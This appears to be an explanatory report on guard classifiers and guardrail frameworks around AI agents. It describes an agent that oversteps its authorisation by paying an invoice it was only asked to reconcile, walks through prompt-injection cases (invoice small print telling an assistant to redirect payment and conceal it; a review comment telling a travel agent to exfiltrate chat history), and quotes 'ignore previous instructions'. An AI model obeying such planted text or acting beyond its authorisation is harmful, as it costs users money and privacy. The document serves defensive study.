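# Guard classifiers for AI agents: screening inputs, tool calls and outputs

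## What is a guard classifier, and where does it sit around an agent?

A guard classifier is a model, separate from the AI system it protects, that reads content or a proposed action and labels it as allowed or not. Developers first built these models for chat services. Llama Guard, for example, classifies a user's message or the assistant's reply. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes guard classifiers as the mainstream open-source safeguard for language models, partly because developers can add one without altering the system it protects.

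Developers now also place guard classifiers around agents, which are language models that call tools and read the results in a loop until a task is done. An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a bad reply in a chat. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that generating a new answer does not restore a deleted file or recall a leaked password.

A guard classifier judges whether a particular message or action is acceptable, and it does this from outside the agent's model, without changing it. Safety training instead changes the model itself so that it tends to avoid harmful actions. Fixed permissions and sandboxes (closed environments that limit which files and networks a program can reach) also differ from a guard classifier, because they apply the same limits in every situation.

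### The agent loop

In a chat turn, the user sends a message, the model replies, and nothing else happens until the user acts on the reply. A guard classifier therefore has two texts to check, the message and the reply.

An agent may call its model several times in one turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a shell command or send an email. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the tool result (whatever the tool returned, often text written by third parties) to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle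 repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

The model only writes requests, and the harness executes them, so another program can intervene between the two steps. Anthropic's agent toolkit lets developers do this through "hooks", pieces of their own code that run before a tool call or after its result comes back, and that can stop the call.

A single turn can include many of these cycles. Anthropic's example of fixing failing tests takes four, a larger job can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions hundreds in one turn. The user may read only the final message, but the main product is often something else. In Codex, it is usually the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine.

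The trajectory is the full ordered record of a run, including user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results. The agent's current prompt may not contain all of it, because both toolkits condense older history when the prompt nears the model's length limit. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a guard classifier needs the user's original wording, it is therefore safer to have it read a stored log than the current prompt.

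### An invoice in eight steps

In this invented example, a small firm uses an AI agent as its office assistant. The agent has access to the firm's email, supplier list and bank account.

| Step | What happens | What a guard classifier can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from Harlow Print | User input |
| 2 | The agent searches the inbox for the invoice | Proposed tool call |
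| 3 | The mail tool returns an email with an invoice for £4,200, new bank details, and small print telling AI assistants to use the new account and not to mention the change | Tool result |
| 4 | The agent looks up Harlow Print in the supplier list | Proposed tool call |
| 5 | The list returns the supplier's address and its old account number | Tool result |
| 6 | The agent requests a payment of £4,200 to the new account | Proposed tool call |
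| 7 | The bank tool confirms the transfer | Tool result |
| 8 | The agent tells the user that it has paid the invoice | Final answer |
| 1–8 | The harness stores the record of the run | Whole trajectory |

Only the small print in step 3 looks wrong by itself. Suppliers do change banks, and the user asked for a payment of this sum to this supplier. The harm comes from the combination of steps 3, 5 and 6. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for agent security, describes a very similar attack, in which a hidden instruction in an invoice makes a financial assistant replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's.

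The small print is a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in content the agent reads and meant to divert it from the user's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) showed that an attacker can do this without access to the conversation, by planting text where the system is likely to retrieve it. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat service, among other systems.

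The weakness arises because language models receive trusted and untrusted text in the same context window. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes the trusted prompt, which the system's designer controls, from untrusted data such as retrieved documents, tool results and web pages. Developers can separate the two with labels and delimiters, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these marks do not create a hard security boundary. One response is a guard classifier trained to recognise planted instructions. It would have nothing to recognise if the email contained only a false account number and no small print, but the firm would still lose £4,200.

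### What each checking place can stop

A check on the user input can refuse a harmful request before the agent does anything. It doesn't help in the invoice example, because the user's request is legitimate and the attack arrives two steps later. According to *Guardrails*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for its agent toolkit, the input check runs alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used tools by the time the check flags a request. Developers can make the agent wait for the check to finish instead.

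Checking the tool result at step 3 gives the best chance of keeping the planted instruction away from the agent. If the guard classifier flags the email there, the harness can withhold it or replace it with a notice. But the classifier must judge the text before anyone knows what the agent will do with it, and honest suppliers also write to announce new bank details. This check also comes too late to prevent harm from the call that fetched the text. For example, a web request can leak customer data in its URL before the classifier sees the reply.

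Step 6 is the last moment at which the firm can keep its money. A verdict on one proposed tool call before the harness executes it is a step-level check. Yang writes such a check as a function

$$\mathcal{F}(h, a) \rightarrow (v, r, c, e),$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ the proposed action, $v$ the verdict, $r$ a risk level, $c$ a confidence and $e$ an explanation. In the invoice case nearly everything depends on $h$. Given only $a$, a transfer of £4,200 to Harlow Print, there is little to object to. Given steps 3 and 5 as well, a guard classifier can compare the two account numbers and notice where the new one came from.

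History also matters when there is no attacker. Jiao and Anderson describe a case where a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent instead pays the right vendor the right amount. This is an overeager action, meaning one that is intended to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorised. A guard can detect it only by comparing the payment with the original request.

A step-level check is limited by its position as well as by the information it receives. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, stress that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. For example, OpenAI's tool checks cover developer-defined function tools but not the toolkit's built-in shell and computer-use tools.

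By step 8 the payment has already gone through, and the sentence reporting it is accurate and harmless. A check on the final answer comes too late to prevent the agent's earlier actions. It can still keep confidential data or abusive text from reaching the user, which is why it made sense in chat.

A trajectory-level check judges a whole recorded run, so it has the most evidence: the request, the small print, the old account number and the payment. It usually happens after the run has ended, too late to block the payment, though someone may still phone the bank in time or cut off the agent's access before the next invoice. A developer could pass the record so far to the guard classifier before step 6, but that would be a step-level check with a long input, which the classifier would have to process at each step.

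Commercial products cover these places unevenly. Microsoft's Foundry service supports checks on user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, though the two tool checks are still in preview and available only for agents. An agent's own guardrail fully overrides that of its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, if an agent's guardrail checks only input and output for violence, its tool calls and responses are not scanned for violence. A separate Microsoft specification for agent controls defines eight interception points, including one at shutdown for logging.

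### What can follow a flag

A flag has no effect by itself, so developers have to choose what the harness does with it. The obvious choice is to block the call, which means the harness does not execute it. In Anthropic's toolkit, the agent then receives a rejection message in place of the tool result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. After a block at step 6, the agent may therefore turn to the account number on file, or it may find another route to the same wrong account.

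The harness can also warn the agent and let it correct itself. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent learns that the guard flagged its call, and must either refuse in plain text or propose a revised call, which the guard checks again. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) puts a cap on this exchange. Its checks, which are simple rules and not classifiers, return specific feedback such as a missing parameter. Once the agent has used up its retries, the system blocks the call for good and alerts a person, with the whole interaction history attached. (Yang uses the word differently: in AgentTrust a "warn" verdict lets the action go ahead.)

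Asking a person seems the natural response to a changed account number. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run pauses before the tool executes, the application can store the run's state, and the same run resumes from that point after approval or rejection. Yang also sends a case to human review whenever the guard itself fails, for instance because the model that judges the call is unreachable. Without this rule, a crashed guard could let everything through.

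For an injection at step 3, a developer might prefer to end the run, because the email may already have influenced the agent's next actions. The invoice then stays unpaid until someone handles it. A milder option is for the harness to log the flag and continue, so developers can see how often a guard classifier would have intervened before they let it block real work. Microsoft offers this annotate-only setting for models but not for agents, where a detection also triggers a block.

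### Counting the errors

Many guard classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the classifier flags an item. For example, a developer might test one classifier at three thresholds on a hypothetical set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless tool calls.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
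| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 980 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 998 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through. At a threshold of 0.5, they are 80% and 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard wrongly flags, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches 15 more harmful calls but also stops 80 more harmless ones. Raising it to 0.8 eliminates almost all false alarms but misses half the attacks. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier or better information.

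These rates alone aren't enough to judge how far to trust a single flag, because that also depends on how common harmful calls are. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the guard at 0.5 raises about 200 false alarms in every 10,000 calls and has a four-in-five chance of catching the harmful one.

Tests of whole agents use different measures. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a simulated environment of email, banking, Slack and travel tools, with 97 user tasks and 629 security cases that each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes, measured with and without an attack. Neither follows directly from the classifier's error rates, because an agent may ignore an injection that the guard missed, and a guard that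 ends the run stops both the attack and the user's task.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran into that problem with an early detector that read every tool result and aborted the agent on any detection. It cut the attack success rate to about 8%, but its false positives significantly lowered utility. Some newer systems have the same problem. *CT0* (2026) reports a test on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks each. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a second guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks, so such a large loss is not inevitable. The samples are small, and fixed attacks are weak evidence of how a guard would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

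Fixed rules can also block legitimate actions. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of permitted payees lowered utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The two models tested had already resisted every attack without any defence, so the list could not reduce attack success on these tasks. A list of known accounts would have stopped the payment at step 6 whether or not Harlow Print had really changed banks.

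## How does a chat safety classifier such as Llama Guard reach a verdict?

Llama Guard is Meta's family of open guard classifiers for chat. Each is a language model that is given a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Most other chat guards are variations on this design. A strong recent guard catches about four in five harmful replies on English test sets, though results vary widely between test sets.

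### One call, from template to score

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the prompt template for Llama Guard 4. The template opens with an instruction to check either the user's or the assistant's messages for unsafe content. It then lists the hazard categories, each with a code such as S1 and an optional description, followed by the conversation. It ends with an instruction to judge only the last message from the chosen speaker. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". If it reads "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

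To check a user's message, the developer gives the guard the conversation without the assistant's reply. Checking the reply requires both messages, because the guard needs the user's message as context.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first version, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The check on the question returns "safe", and the check on the reply returns "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. Llama Guard 4's list puts theft under S2, non-violent crimes. Meta's sample conversation, about the colours of an apple and the sky, is harmless, so the correct output is the single word "safe".

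Developers can also get a number out of the same call. At each position in its output, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. In the first Llama Guard, "safe" and "unsafe" were single tokens, so the first position decided the whole verdict. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes using that token's probability as the score:

$$s = P(\text{first token} = \text{unsafe} \mid \text{categories, conversation}), \qquad \text{flag if } s \geq \tau,$$

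where $\tau$ is the threshold that the developer picks. Suppose the guard gives the tiger reply a score of 0.97, the reply about the sky 0.01, and a locksmith's explanation of how to open a jammed safe 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the tiger reply, while a threshold of 0.2 also flags the locksmith. A developer who uses only the written word gets a threshold of about 0.5 in effect, since the model normally writes the likelier of the two words. Some software offers nothing else. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, for example, describes a wrapper that returns the verdict and the codes but no score.

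The model writes the category codes after the verdict, so they cannot influence it and are closer to labels than to reasons for the decision. If a developer wants a separate score for one category, Inan and colleagues suggest putting only that category in the prompt and reading the first token again. This takes one call per category.

Like the agents in section 1, the guard is vulnerable to prompt injection, because its instructions and the conversation it judges are in the same prompt. Inan and colleagues warn of this, as does Meta for Llama Guard 4.

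### Training the guard to follow the list

Inan and colleagues built the first version from Llama 2 7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters. They took opening messages from an Anthropic dataset and used Meta's internal models to write both compliant and refusing replies. Meta's red team, which usually attacks models to find faults, then labelled the results. Three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses were used for training. Without this training, the same Llama 2 model produced only malformed answers to the template.

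A guard could memorise the categories during training and ignore the list in its prompt. To prevent this, the team removed random categories from the list when the example did not violate them. In other cases they removed every violated category and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. After this training, the guard should classify the tiger reply as unsafe only if the list covers theft.

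Developers can therefore edit the policy without retraining the guard. Inan and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's moderation dataset, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with a few examples added for each category. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856. These results date from 2023 and are now useful mainly as evidence that editing the category list worked.

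### What the hazard categories cover

Meta's first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, has 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 uses a standard taxonomy of thirteen hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and expands coverage to eight languages.

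The thirteen hazards are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content and elections. Some need to be adapted to the product. For example, "specialised advice" covers medical, financial and legal advice, so a clinic's chatbot would have to drop or rewrite it. Judging defamation, intellectual property or election claims can require current knowledge that the guard may lack, so Meta recommends more complex systems where these hazards matter a lot.

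The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 added a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, for assistants that can run code. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines it as responses meant to abuse a code interpreter, for example by overloading the machine, escaping the container that isolates the code, or gaining extra privileges. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 did not include this category, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B*.

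Code interpreter abuse is the only category written for tool calls, and its examples are all attacks on the system that runs the code. They don't cover a command that deletes the wrong folder or a payment to the wrong account. Fraud falls under non-violent crimes, but in the invoice example from section 1, the guard would first have to detect that the payment was fraudulent. Meta's published accuracy figures for Llama Guard 4 average over S1 to S13 only, so they don't show how well it detects code interpreter abuse.

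Meta released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). The model has 12 billion parameters and accepts several images along with text. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a larger general model, by keeping only the part of each specialised layer that handles every input, then training the smaller model for safety classification. The template and the form of the verdict have changed little since 2023.

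### Other ways to reach a verdict

*WildGuard* (2024) describes a guard that judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. The refusal label is useful because the same request can lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer. It also lets a developer count how often an assistant refuses harmless requests, which a developer can't do with a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

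The prompt for Google's ShieldGemma contains a yes-or-no question about whether a text violates a given policy. The model's score is based on the probability of "Yes" relative to that of "No", which is similar to Llama Guard's first-token score. To find out which rule a text breaks, a developer can check it against one rule at a time.

A guard with only two labels has to mark a case safe or unsafe even when reasonable policies differ on it. The Qwen Team at Alibaba added a third label, "controversial", for such cases (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). To find them, the team trained models on different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that some flagged content readily and others reluctantly. The team labelled an example controversial when these models disagreed about it. The developer chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial items as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats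 them as safe.

Qwen3Guard also has a version that checks a reply while the assistant is still writing it. A small classification layer on top of the language model outputs a label after every token, instead of a written verdict. The system flags the reply once two consecutive tokens are labeled unsafe or controversial, so a single stray label isn't enough to stop it. The Qwen Team tested the timing on 813 replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In about 86% of them, the first flagged token fell in that sentence. Average accuracy was about two points lower than for the version that reads whole replies. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also score replies token by token. This is less useful for tool calls, because the harness doesn't act until the call is complete.

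IBM's Granite Guardian includes a check for function calls (also called tool calls). The check compares a proposed call with the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, and looks for errors such as an invented parameter. This makes it more relevant to agents than the other designs here. But it mainly tests whether the call is correct, so it may miss a well-formed payment to an attacker's account.

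OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters, receives a policy from the developer at run time and reasons about it in writing before giving a verdict. Developers can edit Llama Guard's list too, but Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token. *Shieldstral* (2026) compares the two approaches on a test of how well guards adapt to different policies. On that test, gpt-oss-safeguard came first with an F1 (a combined accuracy measure explained below) of 94.1%. Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters and outputs a single token, scored 91.3%. Reasoning may account for part of the gap, but gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly seven times larger, and writing out its reasoning takes considerably more computation per verdict.

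### Accuracy on single turns

F1 is the usual score for comparing these guards. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In section 1's hypothetical test, precision and recall were both 80% at a threshold of 0.5, so F1 was also 80%. With ten times as many harmless calls and the same error rates, F1 would drop to about 42%. F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are therefore not directly comparable, and F1 cannot replace the false positive rate.

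Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) collected the F1 scores in the table for *HaloGuard 2.0*. Their company, Astroware AI, makes the HaloGuard models in the last row. They copied the other guards' scores from earlier reports, mainly the Qwen Team's and Shieldstral's.

| Guard | Parameters | English replies | English requests | Replies in 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 65.6 | 70.0 | 50.4 |
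| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 68.9 | 75.9 | 53.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 70.5 | 79.4 | 65.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 80.9 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 83.6 | 86.2 | 77.6 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8B | 83.6 | 90.9 | 83.1 |

The English request column averages results from seven test sets, and the English reply column averages results from six. The last column uses PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test set, but its gpt-oss-safeguard figure comes from a slightly different version of that set. The HaloGuard row covers three separate models, one for each column.

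HaloGuard's scores for replies are probably too favourable. Lenin and colleagues chose the English model's thresholds on the same six test sets they used to score it. This seems to matter little, because the average was 83.3 when they chose thresholds on one half of each set and tested on the other. The training data is a bigger concern. The model scored 72.8 after a first round of training. The team then studied its mistakes, including those on the six test sets, and wrote new training examples to correct them. They removed copies and near-copies of the test items, but the new examples still targeted the kinds of mistake that those tests measure. The multilingual model went through a similar process. The Qwen Team's report describes no such round, so Qwen3Guard's 83.6 is better evidence of how well a chat guard can classify replies, although Qwen3Guard's developers also tested their own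 model.

False positive rates are harder to find than F1 scores. The next table brings together those that Meta, Lenin and colleagues and Mozilla.ai measured.

| Guard | Test set | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's in-house set, English replies | 11% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's in-house set, replies in seven other languages | 3% | 57% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Six English sets of replies, pooled | 14.3% | 19.5% |
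| HaloGuard 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 replies | 27.0% | 7.9% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | WildGuardTest replies | 4.9% | 30.1% |
| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual model | PolyGuardPrompts replies, 17 languages | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest, harmless requests that sound risky | 2.8% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | OR-Bench, harmless requests that sound risky | 12.6% | – |

The false positive rate should be lower on everyday requests than on these test sets, where even harmless items often concern weapons or drugs. None of these sources measures how much lower.

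### Unfamiliar data, other languages and harmless requests

A guard tends to score best on the test set its own developers built. The first Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Inan and colleagues' own set of prompts but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations it had not been trained on. Llama Guard 4 beat Llama Guard 3 by 8 points of F1 on Meta's in-house English test, but did worse than Llama Guard 3 on both English requests and English replies in the Qwen Team's comparison. In that comparison, its F1 on replies ranged from 88.9 on XSTest to 42.5 on SafeRLHF, both public sets.

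Part of this variation comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Meta declined to publish comparisons with competing guards because they follow other policies, and the same objection applies when outsiders test Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard shows the size of the effect, since its strict and loose modes treat borderline cases differently. On requests from the Aegis dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation data, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Changing the mode moved the score by more than 12 points on each dataset, which is larger than most of the gaps between rival guards in the F1 table.

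Errors in the test labels also affect guards' scores. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to policy disagreements, with some overlap between causes. A company reviewing its own model's mistakes has an incentive to blame the test, but even if the true shares are half as large, a difference of one or two points between guards is weak evidence that one is better.

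A developer can close some of the gap by training the classifier further on labelled examples from their own service. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard, after further training on a fifth of the ToxicChat data, matched an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

Guards tend to miss more harmful content in languages other than English. Llama Guard 4's recall on Meta's test fell from 69% in English to 43% across seven other languages. Its false positive rate also fell, from 11% to 3%, so it was flagging less of everything. WildGuard's F1 on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, was 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Training on many languages helps a great deal. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, whose developers say it supports 119 languages and dialects, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic on the same set in strict mode. Some gaps remain, however. The multilingual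 HaloGuard model missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English but 22.2% in Hindi.

Guard classifiers can mistake harmless requests for harmful ones when the two share words or topics. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard reacted to "kill the lights" and to "shoot" meaning to take photographs. The measured false positive rate also depends heavily on the test. In the two results above, Llama Guard 3's rate was more than four times as high on OR-Bench as on XSTest.

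HaloGuard's developers also traced some false alarms to the guard classifying a reply by the request that preceded it. They built 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one was safe and the other turned harmful partway through. After the first round of training, the guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, as random mistakes would sometimes have caused it to do, so Lenin and colleagues concluded that it was deciding mainly from the request. Nearly all the harmful replies in its training data had been harmful from the first token, so it could do well in training without using much of the reply.

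In one experiment to correct this habit, a model trained only on the corrective examples detected 72.6% of the replies that turned harmful partway through, with an average F1 of 76.3. Averaging its weights with those of the original guard raised F1 to 81.0 but cut detection of those replies to 47.6%. The paired replies came from the same process as the corrective training data, which favours the corrected model. Still, a guard can improve on standard tests while relying less on the text it is supposed to judge. This would be a serious problem in the invoice example, where the request gives no warning.

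## How do NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall place several checks around an agent?

A guard such as Llama Guard classifies one message at a time, but a developer may want a different check at each point of an agent's run. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's LlamaFirewall are open-source frameworks that run classifiers and fixed rules at chosen points around a model, then act on the results.

NeMo Guardrails mainly checks the text that passes between the user and the model. By default, its current version checks little of the traffic between an agent and its tools. Meta designed LlamaFirewall for agents. In Meta's own test, it stopped about 90% of the prompt injections that had succeeded without it, but also about a tenth of the ordinary tasks that the agents had completed without it.

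### The five rails of NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA calls each check or rule a "rail". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds.

| Rail | What it acts on | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message, before the model runs | Block harmful requests, hide personal data |
| Retrieval | Passages fetched from a document store | Filter out untrusted passages |
| Dialog | The course of the conversation | Keep the assistant to set topics or steps |
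| Execution | Tool calls and their results | Check arguments and returned data |
| Output | The model's reply | Remove unsafe text, check facts |

Input and output rails are the most common. Either can call a dedicated guard classifier or prompt an ordinary language model to do the check. In NVIDIA's sample configuration, the input rail's prompt contains a company policy, the user's message and a yes-or-no question about whether to block the message. ShieldGemma's prompt in section 2 has much the same form.

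Dialog rails are more complex to build because they depend on what has happened so far in the conversation. Developers write them in Colang, a small programming language NVIDIA made for the purpose. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* describes a conversation as a stream of events, such as a user's message, a model's reply, or the result of an action. A Colang script, called a flow, specifies what should follow a given pattern of events. Version 1.0 is still the default, and version 2.0 is in beta.

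NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* traces the question "how many unemployed people were there in March?" through the system. The framework finds the five most similar messages among the developer's examples and prompts the model to reduce the question to a short label, here "ask about headline numbers". If a flow covers that label, the flow determines the next step. Otherwise the model chooses, with the five most relevant flows in its prompt as guidance. The next step can be an action or a reply. For a reply, the framework retrieves relevant passages and the model writes the answer. The framework then looks for another step and stops when there is none.

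A developer can add a check anywhere in this sequence. In one NVIDIA example, a flow runs a fact-checking action after any answer about a report. If the accuracy score is below 0.5, the flow withdraws the answer and the assistant replies that it doesn't know. The rule is fixed, but it runs only if a language model labels the question as being about the report, so a mislabelled question could avoid the check.

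### A tool call in the current version

In NeMo Guardrails 0.24.1, the latest version in NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, developers can connect the guardrails to an agent in several ways, and the path of a tool call depends on which one they choose.

The default engine does not run tool results through the input rails. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the framework trusts these results by default. In its example, a user asks for a share price on behalf of a client, and a lookup tool returns "BOMB ME" as the client's ID. With only input rails switched on, the assistant repeats the phrase to the user, but adding an output rail produces a refusal instead. NVIDIA therefore recommends output rails, which help with offensive text but run too late to stop a harmful action such as the invoice payment in section 1.

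Developers who build agents with LangChain, a popular programming library, can use a component that runs the input rails before every model call and the output rails after it. The rails check only the text of each message, and a tool call's arguments are in a separate field. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, the rails would therefore miss a social security number in the body of an email that the agent is about to send. Tool results skip the input rails here too. Some output rails also produce false positives, because a message that contains only a tool call often has no text, and they flag the empty text as a violation. NVIDIA's workaround is to disable the output rails, but it warns that this also removes the last check on anything harmful that came in through a tool.

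A newer engine, IORails, does examine tool calls, though it is experimental and developers have to switch it on. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes two checks, neither of which uses a classifier:

- A tool call must name a tool that the developer has declared, and its arguments must fit the declared format. The engine blocks a call to an undeclared "delete_database" tool, for example, or a weather request with no city.
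- A tool result must answer an earlier call, carry the right tool name and have a valid format. The engine does not check what the result says.

Both checks block the request if they fail to run properly, which is the safer choice. But if a rail name is misspelled in the configuration, the framework can fall back to the default engine, skip the tool checks and log only a warning.

IORails would let the invoice attack through. The email at step 3 is a valid answer to the agent's search. The payment at step 6 names a permitted tool and contains an amount and an account number in the right format. These checks can catch an agent that invents a tool or omits an argument, but a competent agent following an attacker's instructions will usually make well-formed calls.

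NVIDIA's *Overview of the NeMo Guardrails Toolkit* describes execution rails as checks on a tool call's parameters that can also filter the tool's response before the model receives it. A developer could write an execution rail that has a guard classifier check the email and the payment. The framework provides a place for this check, but the developer still has to supply the classifier and the policy. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes putting rails in a gateway between agents and their tools, where a company can define them once.

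Yang, whose AgentTrust is a competing system, adds that NeMo's rails check for keywords or use a model's verdict and do not reason about sequences of steps. A guard would need to reason that way in the invoice example.

### PromptGuard 2

LlamaFirewall has three main scanners, and developers can add their own by writing a text pattern or a prompt. Meta uses the framework in production. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an agent that plans holidays. An attacker hides a comment on a travel review site that instructs the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's web address. PromptGuard 2 scans the page, and if it flags the comment, the framework keeps the page out of the agent's prompt. If PromptGuard 2 misses the comment, AlignmentCheck may detect that the agent has stopped planning a holiday and started summarising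 private messages. If so, the framework halts the run before the agent sends anything.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier built on DeBERTa, a language model that reads a whole text and outputs scores instead of writing an answer. It comes in two sizes, which Meta labels 86M and 22M for their millions of parameters. It receives only the text to be checked, without a policy or the user's request. It looks for the explicit wording of a jailbreak, a text written to make a model abandon its rules. Typical signs are phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", an order to play a malicious role, or symbols that imitate the formatting of the model's own prompt. Attackers often reuse this wording, so a small model can learn it.

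The first PromptGuard tried to detect any text that might redirect an agent, which caused too many false alarms. Whether an instruction is an attack often depends on what the user wanted. "Forward this to the accounts team" may be an ordinary request in one email and an attempt to steal data in another, and a classifier given only the email can't distinguish the two. For version 2, Meta limited the target to explicit jailbreaks and left the subtler cases to AlignmentCheck. It also enlarged the training data, changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, and countered attacks that split words with extra spaces.

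Chennabasappa and colleagues compared the versions on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, taken from different datasets than the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | AUC, English | AUC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 |
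| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. By that measure, PromptGuard 1 was slightly better in English than the larger PromptGuard 2 model. But when its threshold was set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it missed about 79% of attacks. An agent may read dozens of harmless tool results in a run, so recall at a low false positive rate is a more useful measure than AUC.

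The smaller model is several times faster, but its recall in English is about nine points lower. It does worse in other languages, probably because Meta built it from a model with no multilingual training.

### AlignmentCheck and CodeShield

LlamaFirewall uses PromptGuard 2 to check what the agent reads and AlignmentCheck to check what it does. After each action, the framework sends a large language model the user's original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and the latest action with any reasoning the agent wrote. The model describes the action, explains whether it fits the request, and ends with a verdict of true or false. Meta gave general models, mainly its own Llama 4 Maverick, a fixed set of instructions with six worked examples instead of training a special model.

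In one AgentDojo run, the user asks an agent to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. The agent opens Dora's site and then requests an unrelated address, www.true-informations.com. AlignmentCheck flags this request because the user never mentioned that address, so it doesn't need to detect the planted instruction.

AlignmentCheck's instructions are deliberately lenient. An action related to the user's goal counts as aligned even if it doesn't directly serve that goal, and the model should give the agent the benefit of the doubt. This reduces false alarms but can let overeager actions through. AlignmentCheck might well allow the payment in section 1's reconciliation case, because the payment is clearly related to the user's request.

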